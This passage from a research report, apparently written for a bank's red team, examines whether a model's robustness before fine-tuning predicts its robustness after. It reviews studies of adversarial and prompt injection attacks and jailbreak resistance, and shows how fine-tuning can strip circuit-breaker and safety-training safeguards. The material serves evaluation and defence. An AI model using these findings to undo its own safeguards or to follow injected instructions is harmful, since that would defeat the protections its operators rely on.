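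The frozen test may also predict the final order because it reflects the general quality of a backbone's features more than its resistance to attacks. Average accuracy includes unaltered and naturally damaged images, and a backbone that handles those well probably has features that also help it learn during full fine-tuning.

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that a robustness value calculated for an image from the pre-trained model predicted how well applications built on that model would handle altered versions of the image. The classifiers in that study left the pre-trained model unchanged, so this doesn't show that the model's weaknesses would survive full fine-tuning.

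A model's ranking on one kind of test usually predicted its ranking on another. In the Laval study, the correlation between two tests on the same dataset averaged 0.795 after full fine-tuning, ranging from 0.68 on pictures of pets to 0.85 on pictures of cars. These averages use absolute values, so a complete reversal in ranking would count as perfect agreement. Among small models, the average was only 0.61. Training against one kind of image damage doesn't necessarily help with another. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on blurred images didn't improve its handling of noisy ones, nor did fine-tuning on noisy images help with blurred ones.

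More direct evidence that fine-tuning can reverse a robustness ranking comes from *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024), which compares fine-tuned models with the pre-trained models they came from. After fine-tuning on a small dataset, models pre-trained on the largest web collections, such as LAION-2B, could be less robust than models pre-trained on smaller, curated datasets. Robustness here means accuracy on images unlike the training data, with no attacker involved. Large web collections aren't always a handicap, since a ConvNeXt Base pre-trained on LAION-2B had the second-highest average accuracy in the Laval study.

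### Robustness during ordinary fine-tuning

Most studies measure a model's robustness once, after training. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) measured it repeatedly during ordinary fine-tuning, with no defence. The study fine-tuned one pre-trained vision transformer, ViT-Base, using seven methods and six datasets, which produced 231 models. Its main attack could change each colour value by at most one step out of 255, a quarter of the limit in the Laval study.

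On Caltech256, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, accuracy on attacked images rose to about 25% after roughly 400 training steps, then fell to about 10%. Accuracy on ordinary images reached about 90% within 1,000 steps and stayed high. By the end, the attack made the model misclassify roughly eight of every nine images it would otherwise have classified correctly.

The early rise in accuracy under attack comes mainly from the model learning the task. Its new final layer starts with random weights, so at first it can only guess, whether or not an image has been attacked. The later fall is a loss of robustness, since the model's accuracy on ordinary images keeps improving.

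Robustness fell at different rates depending on which parts of the network the training changed. It fell slightly more gradually with LoRA and other methods that work in or around the attention layers. BitFit, which changes only the constants added within each layer, reached higher peaks but lost robustness faster. BitFit gave the best balance of accuracy and robustness on the two simplest datasets, while Compacter, which adds small trainable modules, did best on the three harder ones. Changing every weight gave a below-average balance on most datasets.

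A comparison between two models could therefore depend on when they are tested. If one model peaks at step 400 and another at step 800, the first will be declining at step 600 while the second is still rising. Li and colleagues used only one starting model, so they can't show whether this happens in practice.

They explain the decline by suggesting that a model gains its last few points of accuracy from many weak cues, which tiny changes to an image can flip. To support this, they calculate how strong each cue must be for a simple classifier to reach 99% accuracy:

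minimum strength = 2.33 ÷ √(k + d)

Here d is the number of pre-trained weights and k is the number that fine-tuning changes. Changing more weights lowers the minimum, which would let the model rely on weaker cues. But the calculation is flawed, because full fine-tuning in these equations doubles every weight, which leaves all of this classifier's decisions unchanged. The explanation may still be right, but the support for it comes from the experiments.

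Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image followed a different pattern. When Li and colleagues trained models on one style of picture, such as clip art, and tested them on others, accuracy rose, levelled off, and then declined only slightly at the end. A model may therefore keep one kind of robustness through fine-tuning but lose the other.

John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, also compared fine-tuned image models, but their results are too unreliable to add much. They tested only three networks, none before fine-tuning. On two of the four datasets, one network's published accuracy is identical under random noise and under a gradient-based attack, which suggests a copying error.

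### Text classifiers and their descendants

Developers often fine-tune a classifier that someone else has already fine-tuned. In *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) collected records of 45,688 text classifiers from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and traced which ones were fine-tuned from which. They then attacked ten pairs, each consisting of a starting model and its fine-tuned version. Their six attack methods alter a text slightly, for example by misspelling a word or replacing it with a synonym.

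In eight pairs, both models used BERT, an early transformer for classifying text, or a close relative of it. The attack success rate rose in all eight, by 16.84 percentage points on average. It rose by more than 30 points in one pair and more than 35 in another, so the other six must have averaged less than 12. The remaining two pairs used ELECTRA, a related design pre-trained to spot replaced words, and both became more robust. The researchers' summary gives an average rise of 12.60 points. If that covers all ten pairs, the attack success rate for the ELECTRA pairs fell by about 4 points on average.

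Qin and colleagues suggest that ELECTRA's pre-training prepares it for attacks that replace words. That is plausible, but two pairs are very little evidence, and the test texts, all from English film and product reviews, are a poor fit for many of these models. In one of the two pairs with the largest losses, fine-tuning turned a detector of hate speech in English tweets into a detector of harassment in Spanish tweets. An English film review has no correct label for such a detector, so it is unclear what a successful attack on the detector means.

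The study also tested whether particular weaknesses carried over. Texts that attackers could use to fool the starting model also worked against its descendant 78.57% of the time, though the paper's introduction gives 71.3%. Texts in general worked 58.24% of the time, so choosing ones that had worked on the starting model raised the success rate by about 20 points at most.

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) studied ten models with between 110 million and 2.7 billion weights. They fine-tuned one version of each model on 600 examples of a task, such as detecting hate speech. They trained a second version on 12,000 examples of a related task, such as detecting political bias, before fine-tuning it on the same kind of small set. The comparison therefore shows the effect of an extra stage of training, not the difference between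 a model before and after fine-tuning.

The extra stage usually made models easier to attack. The attack success rate rose in every run with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and in 41.7% of runs with Phi-2, the largest model. The percentages fit 12 runs per model, which would mean five for Phi-2, no different from chance. Turbal and colleagues conclude that the extra stage affects larger models less. But they trained the three largest models with LoRA and the other seven by updating all the weights, so size may not be the reason. The study's largest relative rise in attack success rate, 33.5%, was in a larger model, RoBERTa-large, on political bias.

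Calculated from their averages, the Spearman correlation between the ten models' attack success rates with and without the extra stage is 0.83 for hate speech, 0.79 for political bias and 0.35 for gender bias. With ten models, a correlation has to be about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the models stayed in a similar order on two of the three tasks, even though most became less robust.

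### How far this applies to models that follow instructions

These studies are most relevant to language models used as classifiers. An attack on an image or text classifier changes an input's form but not its correct label. Fetterman's rewritten PowerShell scripts were the same kind of attack on Foundation-Sec, since a disguised malicious script is still malicious. If the bank fine-tunes a model to sort scripts or flag phishing emails, it has good reason to expect that ordinary fine-tuning could make the model easier to fool, and that which candidate is most robust could depend on the training method.

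Prompt injection differs from these attacks because an injected instruction adds new meaning to what the model reads, and the model has to work out whose instructions to follow. Limits on pixel values or synonyms don't describe what an attacker may write. A model could ignore misspellings very well and still obey a clear order hidden in an email. Jailbreaks also target refusals, which an image classifier doesn't have. The early rise that Li and colleagues saw has no obvious equivalent in instruction-tuned models, because these already have refusals to lose when fine-tuning starts, while an image classifier with a new final layer has no skill at its task yet.

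The networks in the Laval study are also much smaller than an 8B Llama model. The largest has about 90 million weights, roughly 1% as many, and the researchers say that language models need a study of their own. The study's method would transfer to language models more easily than its numerical results. The bank could give many starting models the same short defensive fine-tuning, rank them by how well they resist fresh attacks, and then give a few of them the full training to check whether the order stays the same.

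## Why fine-tuning can change which model is more robust

The seven sets of experiments had different results on whether models keep their robustness ranking after fine-tuning, partly because they held different variables constant and tested different meanings of "predict".

| Case | Held equal | Fine-tuning that followed | Sense of "predict" tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b | Size, text and training length | None | None | Mamba lost more skill, but Pythia had almost none to lose |
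| Pythia and Qwen2.5 classifiers of different sizes | Pre-training text (Pythia only) | Adversarial training | Level and order | Attack success fell sharply; larger models mostly kept any lead |
| Llama and Foundation-Sec | The pre-trained model behind both | Security text and Cisco's instruction tuning, for Foundation-Sec only | Particular attacks | None of the 19 rewrites that fooled Foundation-Sec fooled Llama |
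| Seven models and CyberLLMInstruct | Fine-tuning data and learning rate | Security-domain | Level and order | Scores collapsed; rank correlation near 0 for prompt injection |
| Three models and two prompt injection defences | The defence | Defensive | Level and order | Attack success fell to a few per cent; rank correlation −0.5 or 0.5 on AgentDojo, depending on the defence |
| Chat models and their fine-tuned versions | Fine-tuning data | General instructions, programming, mathematics | Particular attacks and order | 38% to 70% of working attacks carried over; four models kept their order |
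| 40 image backbones | Fine-tuning data and method | Adversarial training | Order, with frozen backbones standing in for the starting models | Rank correlation 0.77 |

### What it takes for two models to swap places

One way to think about a robustness score after fine-tuning is as a sum:

final robustness = average + effect of the starting model + effect of the fine-tuning + interaction + noise

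The effect of the starting model is its lead or deficit in robustness before fine-tuning. The effect of fine-tuning is the average change in robustness across all the models. The interaction is how much a model's change differs from that average, and noise is the variation between repeats of the same experiment.

When two models get the same fine-tuning, the average and the effect of the fine-tuning cancel out of the comparison. If the interaction between model and fine-tuning is zero, both models change by the same amount and keep their order. The order reverses only if the interaction favours the initially less robust model by more than the starting gap.

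In the prompt injection experiments, Gemma became more robust than Nemotron on AgentDojo after SecAlign++ but not after RAISED. Before fine-tuning, Gemma's attack success rate was 27.8 percentage points higher than Nemotron's. SecAlign++ cut Gemma's rate by 38.4 points and Nemotron's by 7.7. The difference, 30.7 points, was larger than the starting gap, so Gemma ended with the lower rate. RAISED cut the two rates by 38.5 and 11.2 points, a difference of 27.3, so Gemma's rate remained slightly higher.

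In percentage points these two interactions look about equal, but Nemotron's attack success rate started at 11.7%, so it could not fall as far as Gemma's did. The log-odds scale that Howe and colleagues used for attack success avoids this problem. On that scale Gemma started 0.69 behind, and it improved by 1.27 more than Nemotron under SecAlign++ but by only 0.39 more under RAISED. The choice of scale therefore affects how large an interaction looks, but not whether the models swap places.

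If two models really do swap places, there must be an interaction behind it. If they only appear to, the measurement is at fault.

### Robustness that comes from pre-training

Two models can have the same starting score for different reasons, and fine-tuning may remove one kind of robustness but not the other. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pre-trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens. One model learned from unfiltered text. For others, the researchers first removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon, which were about 8% of the pre-training documents. They tested the models on questions about harmless facts that an expert in such weapons would know, so here a lower score is safer.

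The researchers compared filtering with circuit-breaker training, which they applied after pre-training to suppress the same knowledge. At first the two safeguards performed about equally well. Circuit breakers did slightly better when the model chose from a list of answers, and filtering did slightly better when the model rated each answer separately.

A red team that tested the models only before fine-tuning would have found circuit breakers and filtering about equally robust. Fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of ordinary encyclopaedia articles, quickly stopped the circuit breakers from working but did not change the filtered models' scores. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of fine-tuning meant to teach them the missing biology.

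*Deep Ignorance* opens with an explanation from Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves them in place. On this account, the circuit breakers only hid the knowledge, so almost any further training could uncover it, whereas the filtered models had never learned it.

This is good evidence that the source of a model's robustness matters, but it concerns what a model knows, whereas resisting prompt injection depends on what a model does with the text in its prompt. Filtering did not help with that, since the filtered models could use a passage containing the answer when it was in the prompt. None of the safeguards, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning and such a passage together.

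Filtering would also be an odd choice for the bank, since security-domain fine-tuning sets out to teach a model about attacks. Cisco trained Foundation-Sec on 5.1 billion tokens of security text, about 17 times as much as the filtered models resisted. What does carry over is the warning about safeguards that a developer adds late. If one of the bank's candidates owes its low attack success rate to a light layer of safety training, that rate may say little about the model after fine-tuning. (The detection route that Llama and Foundation-Sec share also seems to come from pre-training, but it did not make them equally robust.)

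### Starting models that change more under the same training

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, gave the same kind of instruction tuning to several checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. Before tuning, a checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than one trained on 2.3 trillion. After tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. Its performance had dropped to that of a checkpoint with half as much pre-training.

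Their explanation is that longer pre-training makes a model's weights more sensitive to change. To test this, they trained much smaller models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

They also worked through the mathematics for a simplified network that learns one feature of its data at a time, starting with the strongest. For each new feature, the network's error after the noise changes by at least this much:

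change in error ≥ 2dγ²σ − σ²

Here σ is the strength of the new feature, d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. Learning the feature removes σ² of error, but the noise then disturbs that feature too, which adds 2dγ²σ. If 2dγ² is 1, learning a feature of strength 3 can reduce the error by up to 6, but learning one of strength 0.5 increases it by at least 0.25. Because the network learns weak features last, pre-training past a certain point increases the disturbed network's error.

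Models may become fragile mainly because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, rather than because of the amount of text. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue that the lower rate is the cause in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. They measured sharpness, meaning how much a model's predictions change after a small random change to its weights. In SmolLM3-3B, sharpness stayed flat while the pre-training learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate came down. Forgetting during fine-tuning also jumped at that point. The researchers find this convincing but say they can't technically claim causality.

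The learning rate is unlikely to fully explain the effect. Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero by the end of training for every one of their small models, and the ones with more pre-training were still more sensitive. But a longer run includes more steps at low learning rates, so the two explanations may overlap.

Identical fine-tuning settings can disrupt two models by different amounts. Rofin and colleagues also fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights at various learning rates. Among models that learned the new data equally well, those trained at higher rates lost more of their earlier abilities. Starting with a sharper model had much the same effect as raising the learning rate. The Kent researchers used one learning rate for all seven of their models, so differences in sharpness, which they did not measure, could have caused some of the changes in ranking.

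All of this evidence is about general ability. Models may forget how to refuse harmful requests as easily as they forget how to answer science questions, but neither study tested this. The reversal also did not appear in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model with up to 3 trillion tokens of pre-training. Most of Rofin and colleagues' models had between 1 and 3 billion weights. The bank's candidates would probably be larger and have had much more pre-training, so it is hard to say whether they would show the reversal.

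### Drift back towards pre-training

A model with more safety training can also end up less safe than one with less. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues trained copies of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe replies, then trained each copy on between 100 and 2,000 examples of unsafe replies. The copies trained on more safe replies were safer at first, but they lost that safety faster and ended up less safe than the others.

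The researchers call this rebound and attribute it to the sizes of the datasets. In their theory, a model compresses all its training data, and new data disturbs its fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pre-training data is 1,000 times as large as the safety data, a little new training disturbs the safety behaviour about 1,000 times as much as the behaviour learned in pre-training. They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the weakest spring stretches furthest. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the comparison by arguing that deeper safety training pulls the model further from its pre-trained state, so the force pulling it back is stronger.

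The proof is less reliable than the experiment. It treats the model as if it had learned from all the datasets together, whereas fine-tuning comes after pre-training. It also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as the theory's main limitation.

They also tested whether it is easier to move a model back towards its earlier behaviour than forward. They saved three copies of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later copies on earlier copies' replies (backward) and earlier copies on later copies' replies (forward). Training error was lower going backward in all 27 comparisons, though in one case the figures were 0.1719 and 0.1721. The earlier copies' replies could also have been easier to predict, which would explain the lower error without any pull towards pre-training.

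Rebound was stronger in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pre-training. Springer and colleagues' account would also predict the TinyLlama result, since they and Ji and colleagues both expect a later checkpoint to lose more from the same fine-tuning, though they differ on what it loses. In the OLMo experiments, fine-tuning damaged abilities from pre-training, while Ji and colleagues expect the effects of pre-training to last and those of safety training to be lost. Both could happen in the same model, and a red team could check by measuring refusals and general ability before and after fine-tuning.

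If Llama 3.1 8B had the most safety training of the seven models, rebound would explain why it went from the highest score to the lowest on CyberLLMInstruct, but nobody has tested this. The experiment by Ji and colleagues used deliberately unsafe replies, so it applies better to malicious security data than to the ordinary quiz questions in *AQUA-LLM*.

### Forgetting during adversarial training

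Fine-tuning meant to make a model robust can also erase useful knowledge. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* A classifier's weights moved steadily further from their pre-trained values during adversarial training, and moved further still when the training put more emphasis on robustness. They argued that the model was losing general knowledge of language, such as which words mean nearly the same thing, that would have helped it resist attacks.

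The proposed remedy, RIFT, rewards the classifier for keeping the information in the pre-trained model's features while it learns the task. The table shows accuracy under an attack that swaps words for synonyms. The two tasks are judging film reviews and deciding how the meanings of two sentences relate.

| Task | Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial training | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | BERT | 38.1% | 74.8% | 77.2% |
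| Film reviews | RoBERTa | 42.1% | 70.3% | 73.5% |
| Sentence pairs | BERT | 40.1% | 75.7% | 77.5% |
| Sentence pairs | RoBERTa | 43.4% | 82.6% | 83.5% |

In Dong and colleagues' comparison of training methods, RoBERTa was the more robust model on film reviews after ordinary fine-tuning but the less robust one after adversarial training. A second attack gave the same reversal. On sentence pairs RoBERTa led throughout, so the effect of training on the ranking depended on the task as well as the model. RoBERTa's lead on film reviews after ordinary fine-tuning is uncertain, because it was 4 points and each figure had a standard deviation of more than 2.

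Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main reason for the swap. If RoBERTa had fallen behind because it forgot more, RIFT should have closed most of the gap, but it only reduced BERT's lead from 4.5 points to 3.7.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *ROSE*, attribute more of the vulnerability to what fine-tuning adds. A model may learn shallow cues, such as words that tend to go with a label, which an attacker can then exploit. ROSE is meant to prevent this by updating, at each step, only the weights that pass a stability test. They tested it on two sizes of RoBERTa and four tasks from AdvGLUE, a fixed collection of attacked texts. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, ROSE raised average accuracy from 24.8% to 41.1% for the smaller model and from 55.4% to 64.3% for the larger. The smaller model gained almost twice as many percentage points but remained well behind the larger one.

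R-Drop, one of the methods compared with ROSE, had opposite effects on the two model sizes. It trains a model to give consistent answers when random parts of the network are switched off. On a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, it raised the smaller model's accuracy under attack by 1.5 points and lowered the larger model's by 7.4.

### Weak models that look robust

An injected instruction succeeds only if the model attempts it and can carry it out. Suppose a weak model attempts 60% of injected instructions but completes only 20% of those it attempts, for an attack success rate of 12%. A stronger model attempts only 20% but completes 80% of those, for a rate of 16%, so the weak model looks more robust. If security-domain fine-tuning then raises the weak model's completion rate to 70%, its attack success rate rises to 42%, even though it still attempts 60% of injected instructions.

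Dividing each model's AgentDojo attack success rate by the share of ordinary tasks it completed (48.5% for Nemotron and 84.5% for Gemma) roughly corrects for this. The corrected rates are 24% for Nemotron and 47% for Gemma, so Nemotron's weakness at the tasks probably explains some of its early lead but not all of it. The correction assumes that the attackers' tasks were about as hard as the users'.

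With jailbreaks, a model can have the opposite problem and look easy to attack because it refused few harmful requests to begin with. Without any attack, the smallest Qwen2.5 model that Howe and colleagues tested refused 55.6% of harmful requests and the largest refused 98.1%. They therefore attacked each model only with requests it had refused. This is sensible, but it means the models were tested on different requests. The smallest model faced only those it most easily recognised as harmful, which could make it look more robust than it is.

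### Scores with no room to move, and attacks made for one model

A test can't rank models that all score near the top or the bottom. The benchmark in Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, was too hard for Pythia and too easy for SmolLM3-3B, which scored at least 0.983 both with and without an attack.

Defensive fine-tuning makes it harder to measure which model is more robust, because it pushes attack success rates towards zero. Suppose the true rates for two defended models are 1% and 3%. If a red team makes 100 separate attempts on each, there is about a 22% chance that the models will tie or rank in the wrong order. More attempts or a stronger attack would make the ranking more reliable.

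The choice of attack can also favour one model, because attacks optimised against one model often fail on others. If the bank's red team develops its prompts on the first candidate and reuses them on the second, the second will look more robust than it is. If the team then develops new prompts for each model after fine-tuning, the second may seem to have become less robust only because the first test overestimated its robustness.

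Even in a fair set of attacks, different attacks may rank the same models differently. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering did better than circuit breakers on average against a form of GCG, but worse when the attacker put 16 example questions with answers in the prompt. A red team that used one of these attacks before fine-tuning and the other afterwards could find that the ranking had reversed even if neither model had changed.

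### How noise lowers a correlation

Random error in either measurement makes starting robustness look like a worse predictor than it is. The standard formula for this, called attenuation, is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability before × reliability after)

Reliability is the share of the variation between models' scores that reflects real differences between them. It is 1 for a perfect measurement and 0 for pure noise. Suppose the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.7:

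0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52

A strong relationship would then look like a moderate one. With these reliabilities, even a perfect correlation would appear as only 0.65. (The formula applies exactly to the ordinary correlation between scores and only roughly to Spearman's.)

Noise of this kind doesn't explain the Kent result for prompt injection. If each score was a simple proportion of all 275 attacks, the reliabilities were about 0.84 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after. A true correlation of 0.8 would then have appeared as about 0.70, far from the observed −0.04. But this calculation accounts only for chance in the attacks. Retraining the same model with a different random seed could also change its score, and this variation was large in the FAR AI experiments. The result also rests on only seven models, and using more attacks would not make up for that.

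Noise also means that luck probably explains part of the apparent leader's advantage. With a reliability of 0.6, a model that measures 10 points better than average is probably only about 6 points better, even before fine-tuning.

Some errors raise a correlation instead. The formula holds only if errors before and after fine-tuning are unrelated, but a judge model that misclassifies one candidate's long, cautious answers as harmful may do so both times. The two rankings would then agree partly because both contain the same error.

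## Experiments that would separate pre-training from fine-tuning

A crossed design applies every fine-tuning treatment to every starting model, which lets researchers separate the effect of the starting model from the effect of fine-tuning. Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b suit this design well because they are the same size and were trained on the same text. Le Mercier and colleagues found that Pythia scored close to chance even without an attack, so researchers would first need to give both models the same instruction tuning. If Pythia still can't do the task, they can make the task easier by putting fewer unrelated abstracts between the hostile passage and the questions.

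### Five treatments

Each instruction-tuned model then goes through five treatments, starting from a fresh copy each time.

| Treatment | Training data |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | None |
| Defensive | Requests with injected instructions, paired with answers to the original requests |
| Defensive control | The same requests and answers without the injections |
| Security-domain | Questions and answers about cyber security |
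| Security-domain control | Questions and answers about another subject, such as law |

Each control should match its treatment in number of examples and response length, since Pandey and colleagues found that longer responses correlated with higher attack success. The defensive and security-domain versions need separate analyses. If one lowers the attack success rate by ten points and the other raises it by ten, averaging them would show no effect from security fine-tuning.

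The choice of which weights to train and the learning rate could each favour one architecture. SecAlign++ added its trainable weights only to attention layers, and Mamba has no attention layers, so researchers should update all the weights in both models. The learning rate is harder to equalise, because the same rate can disrupt one model more than the other. Researchers could train both models at several rates and compare them at rates where they learned the new material equally well.

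The experiment then allows four comparisons:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Mamba and Pythia with nothing more | The gap in starting robustness |
| Control and nothing more, same model | The effect of further training on harmless material |
| Security data and its control, same model | The effect of the security content |
| That last effect in Mamba and in Pythia | The interaction between model and security content |

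Suppose attacks succeed against Mamba 30% of the time before fine-tuning, 36% after fine-tuning on legal questions and 41% after fine-tuning on security questions. Fine-tuning in general then accounts for 6 points of the rise and security content for 5. Without the legal questions, a researcher would have attributed all 11 points to the security data. If the three rates for Pythia are 25%, 27% and 40%, security content added 13 points, and Pythia's advantage over Mamba shrank from 5 points to 1.

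### What would count as an answer

Starting robustness predicts the order of the two models if the model that was more robust before fine-tuning is still more robust afterwards, by a margin larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same training. It fails to predict the order if the other model is clearly more robust afterwards. One clear reversal would prove that a ranking can change, but an unchanged order would be weak evidence that rankings usually carry over, because the experiment compares only two models.

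The researchers should also test at least three kinds of attack, since the answer could differ between them: passages that overwrite Mamba's hidden state, prompt injections and jailbreaks. Fine-tuning doesn't give Mamba a store of past tokens like Pythia's, so Pythia might keep a lead against the overwriting passages. Both models would learn their refusals from the same instruction data, so a gap in jailbreak resistance might be easier to close. If so, robustness before fine-tuning would be a useful guide to weaknesses that come from the architecture but a poor guide to weaknesses in refusals.

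Three kinds of attack and two kinds of security fine-tuning give six comparisons, and the models' order could reverse in one of them by chance. The researchers should name the most important comparison before they see any results. They also need to decide how close a starting rate must be to the final one to count as predicting its level, for example within five percentage points.

### A two-by-two example

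Whether two models respond differently to the same training can depend on how the researchers measure the change. Take two invented models that go through the same defensive fine-tuning:

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Fall in points | Before ÷ after | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 4% | 36 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Second | 20% | 2% | 18 | 10 | 2.5 |

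The last column uses the log-odds scale from the FAR AI experiments, but with natural instead of base-10 logarithms. For the first model, the log-odds fall from ln(0.4 ÷ 0.6), or −0.41, to ln(0.04 ÷ 0.96), or −3.18.

The first model improved twice as much as the second in percentage points, which is a large interaction. The two models improved equally when the change is measured as a ratio, which is no interaction, and the first improved slightly more in log-odds. All three descriptions are correct, so a researcher who chose the scale after seeing the data could report whichever result they preferred.

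The number of attacks needed also depends on whether the difference is measured in percentage points or log-odds. With 1,000 separate attempts in each of the four cells, the 18-point difference would be highly significant, at more than eight times its standard error. The difference in log-odds would be about 0.27 with a standard error of 0.30, which is not significantly different from zero. A log-odds difference of that size would need about 4,700 attempts per cell to reach significance.

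Percentage points are best for a bank that expects a thousand attacks a month, because they convert directly into how many fewer attacks will succeed. Log-odds are usually better for studying why models respond differently, since they don't understate the improvement of a model that starts near zero. Ratios depend on whether the researcher counts successful or failed attacks. The share of attacks that succeed falls by a factor of ten for both models, from 40% to 4% for the first and from 20% to 2% for the second. But the share that fails rises by a factor of 1.6 for the first model, from 60% to 96%, and by about 1.2 for the second, from 80% to 98%.

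Researchers who care only about the order of the models can avoid the problem, because the order is the same on every scale.

### Repeating both stages of training

Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b each come from a single pre-training run. If Pythia is more robust than Mamba, the cause could be attention or chance variation between pre-training runs, and repeating only the fine-tuning can't show which.

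To measure how much the pre-training run matters, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pre-trained BERT 25 times with different random seeds for the initial weights and the order of the text, then fine-tuned each copy five times. On ordinary test questions, models from different pre-training runs gave nearly the same answers. On a harder set of sentence pairs, chosen to catch models that rely on superficial cues, accuracy varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pre-training seed. The harder set is more like a robustness test, so a single pre-training run may be an especially poor basis for claims about robustness.

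They also separated the two stages on a test of gender bias, which measures how closely a model's pronoun choices follow the share of men and women in each occupation. The average score for each pre-training run had a standard deviation of 0.11. If the pre-training run had made no difference, the averages of random groups of five results would have had a standard deviation of only 0.05. Most of the variation therefore came from pre-training. Full fine-tuning could add more variation than it did here, because the researchers froze BERT's weights and trained only a small classifier on top.

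To allow for several kinds of chance at once, Sellam and colleagues propose a method called the Multi-Bootstrap:

1. Record how every model did on every test example. If one pre-training run has several fine-tuned versions, average them.
2. Draw a random sample of the pre-training runs, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same with the test examples.
3. Calculate the average score for the sample.
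4. Repeat this about 1,000 times. The spread of the averages shows how uncertain the original result is.

Comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning should use the same pre-training runs on both sides of each sample, because this removes much of the noise. In the gender-bias test, scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 before extra training meant to reduce bias, and from 0.0 to 0.4 afterwards. The ranges overlap, but comparing each model with its own earlier version showed a clear average fall of 0.162. Mamba and Pythia can't share a pre-training run, so a comparison between them has to sample the runs separately and will be less precise.

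One of their experiments compared pre-training with later training by testing whether it helps to use the bias-reducing text throughout pre-training instead of adding it at the end. Using it throughout lowered the bias score by a further 0.064. The difference wasn't significant after allowing for chance in both the models and the test examples (p = 0.132), but ignoring chance in the test examples would have made it look like strong evidence (p = 0.005). Even 25 pre-training runs on each side weren't enough to settle the question, partly because the test covered only 60 occupations.

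*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides similar material for Pythia, which is newer than BERT and works differently. It adds nine pre-training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, making ten per size with the original. Accuracy was generally consistent between runs, although two of the ten models at the largest size had sudden failures during training and ended up clearly worse. Models with similar accuracy still answered some questions differently. Agreement between two runs of the same recipe was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the same is true of attacks, two models could have the same attack success rate but be vulnerable to quite different prompts.

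The study measured accuracy, bias and internal representations, not resistance to attack, and it included no models as large as Pythia-2.8b. But its ten models with 410 million weights would allow a direct test of the main question. A researcher could turn each into a spam classifier, attack it, put it through adversarial training and attack it again. All ten are the same size, unlike the models in the FAR AI experiments, so any agreement between the robustness rankings before and after adversarial training would have to come from other differences between the individual models. The two failed runs could largely determine the correlation, so the researcher should report it with and without them.

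### How many models a ranking needs

The table gives the smallest Spearman correlation that is statistically significant at the 5% level. The last column applies only if the researcher committed in advance to testing for a positive correlation.

| Number of models | Correlation in either direction | Positive correlation only |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Impossible | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
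| 10 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 40 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

These thresholds come from counting the 120 possible ways to rank five models. Only 2 of those rankings give a perfect match or a perfect reversal, so chance alone would produce one of them 1.7% of the time. A correlation of at least 0.9 in either direction occurs in 10 rankings, or 8.3%, which is too often to rule out chance.

In the two prompt injection studies, Dhouib and colleagues compared three models and Chen and colleagues compared four, which is too few for any ranking result to be statistically significant in either direction. The Kent study's correlation of −0.75 for excessive agency, from seven models, is just short of significance. The correlation of 0.77 among 40 image backbones is clearly significant, but many of those backbones share an architecture and so are not fully independent.

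A result that misses the threshold doesn't show that starting robustness has no predictive value. If the true correlation is 0.6, a study needs about 20 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If measurement noise lowers the observed correlation to 0.4, the study needs nearly 50. None of the studies of security fine-tuning on language models described so far tested close to that many.

The sample size for testing the effect of starting robustness is the number of starting models, so several checkpoints of one model don't count separately. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) analysed 65 models, but all came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 64 of them were eight checkpoints from each of eight training methods. The researchers acknowledge that these models are not independent and don't use their p-values as formal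 tests.

### Attacks, checkpoints and ordinary ability

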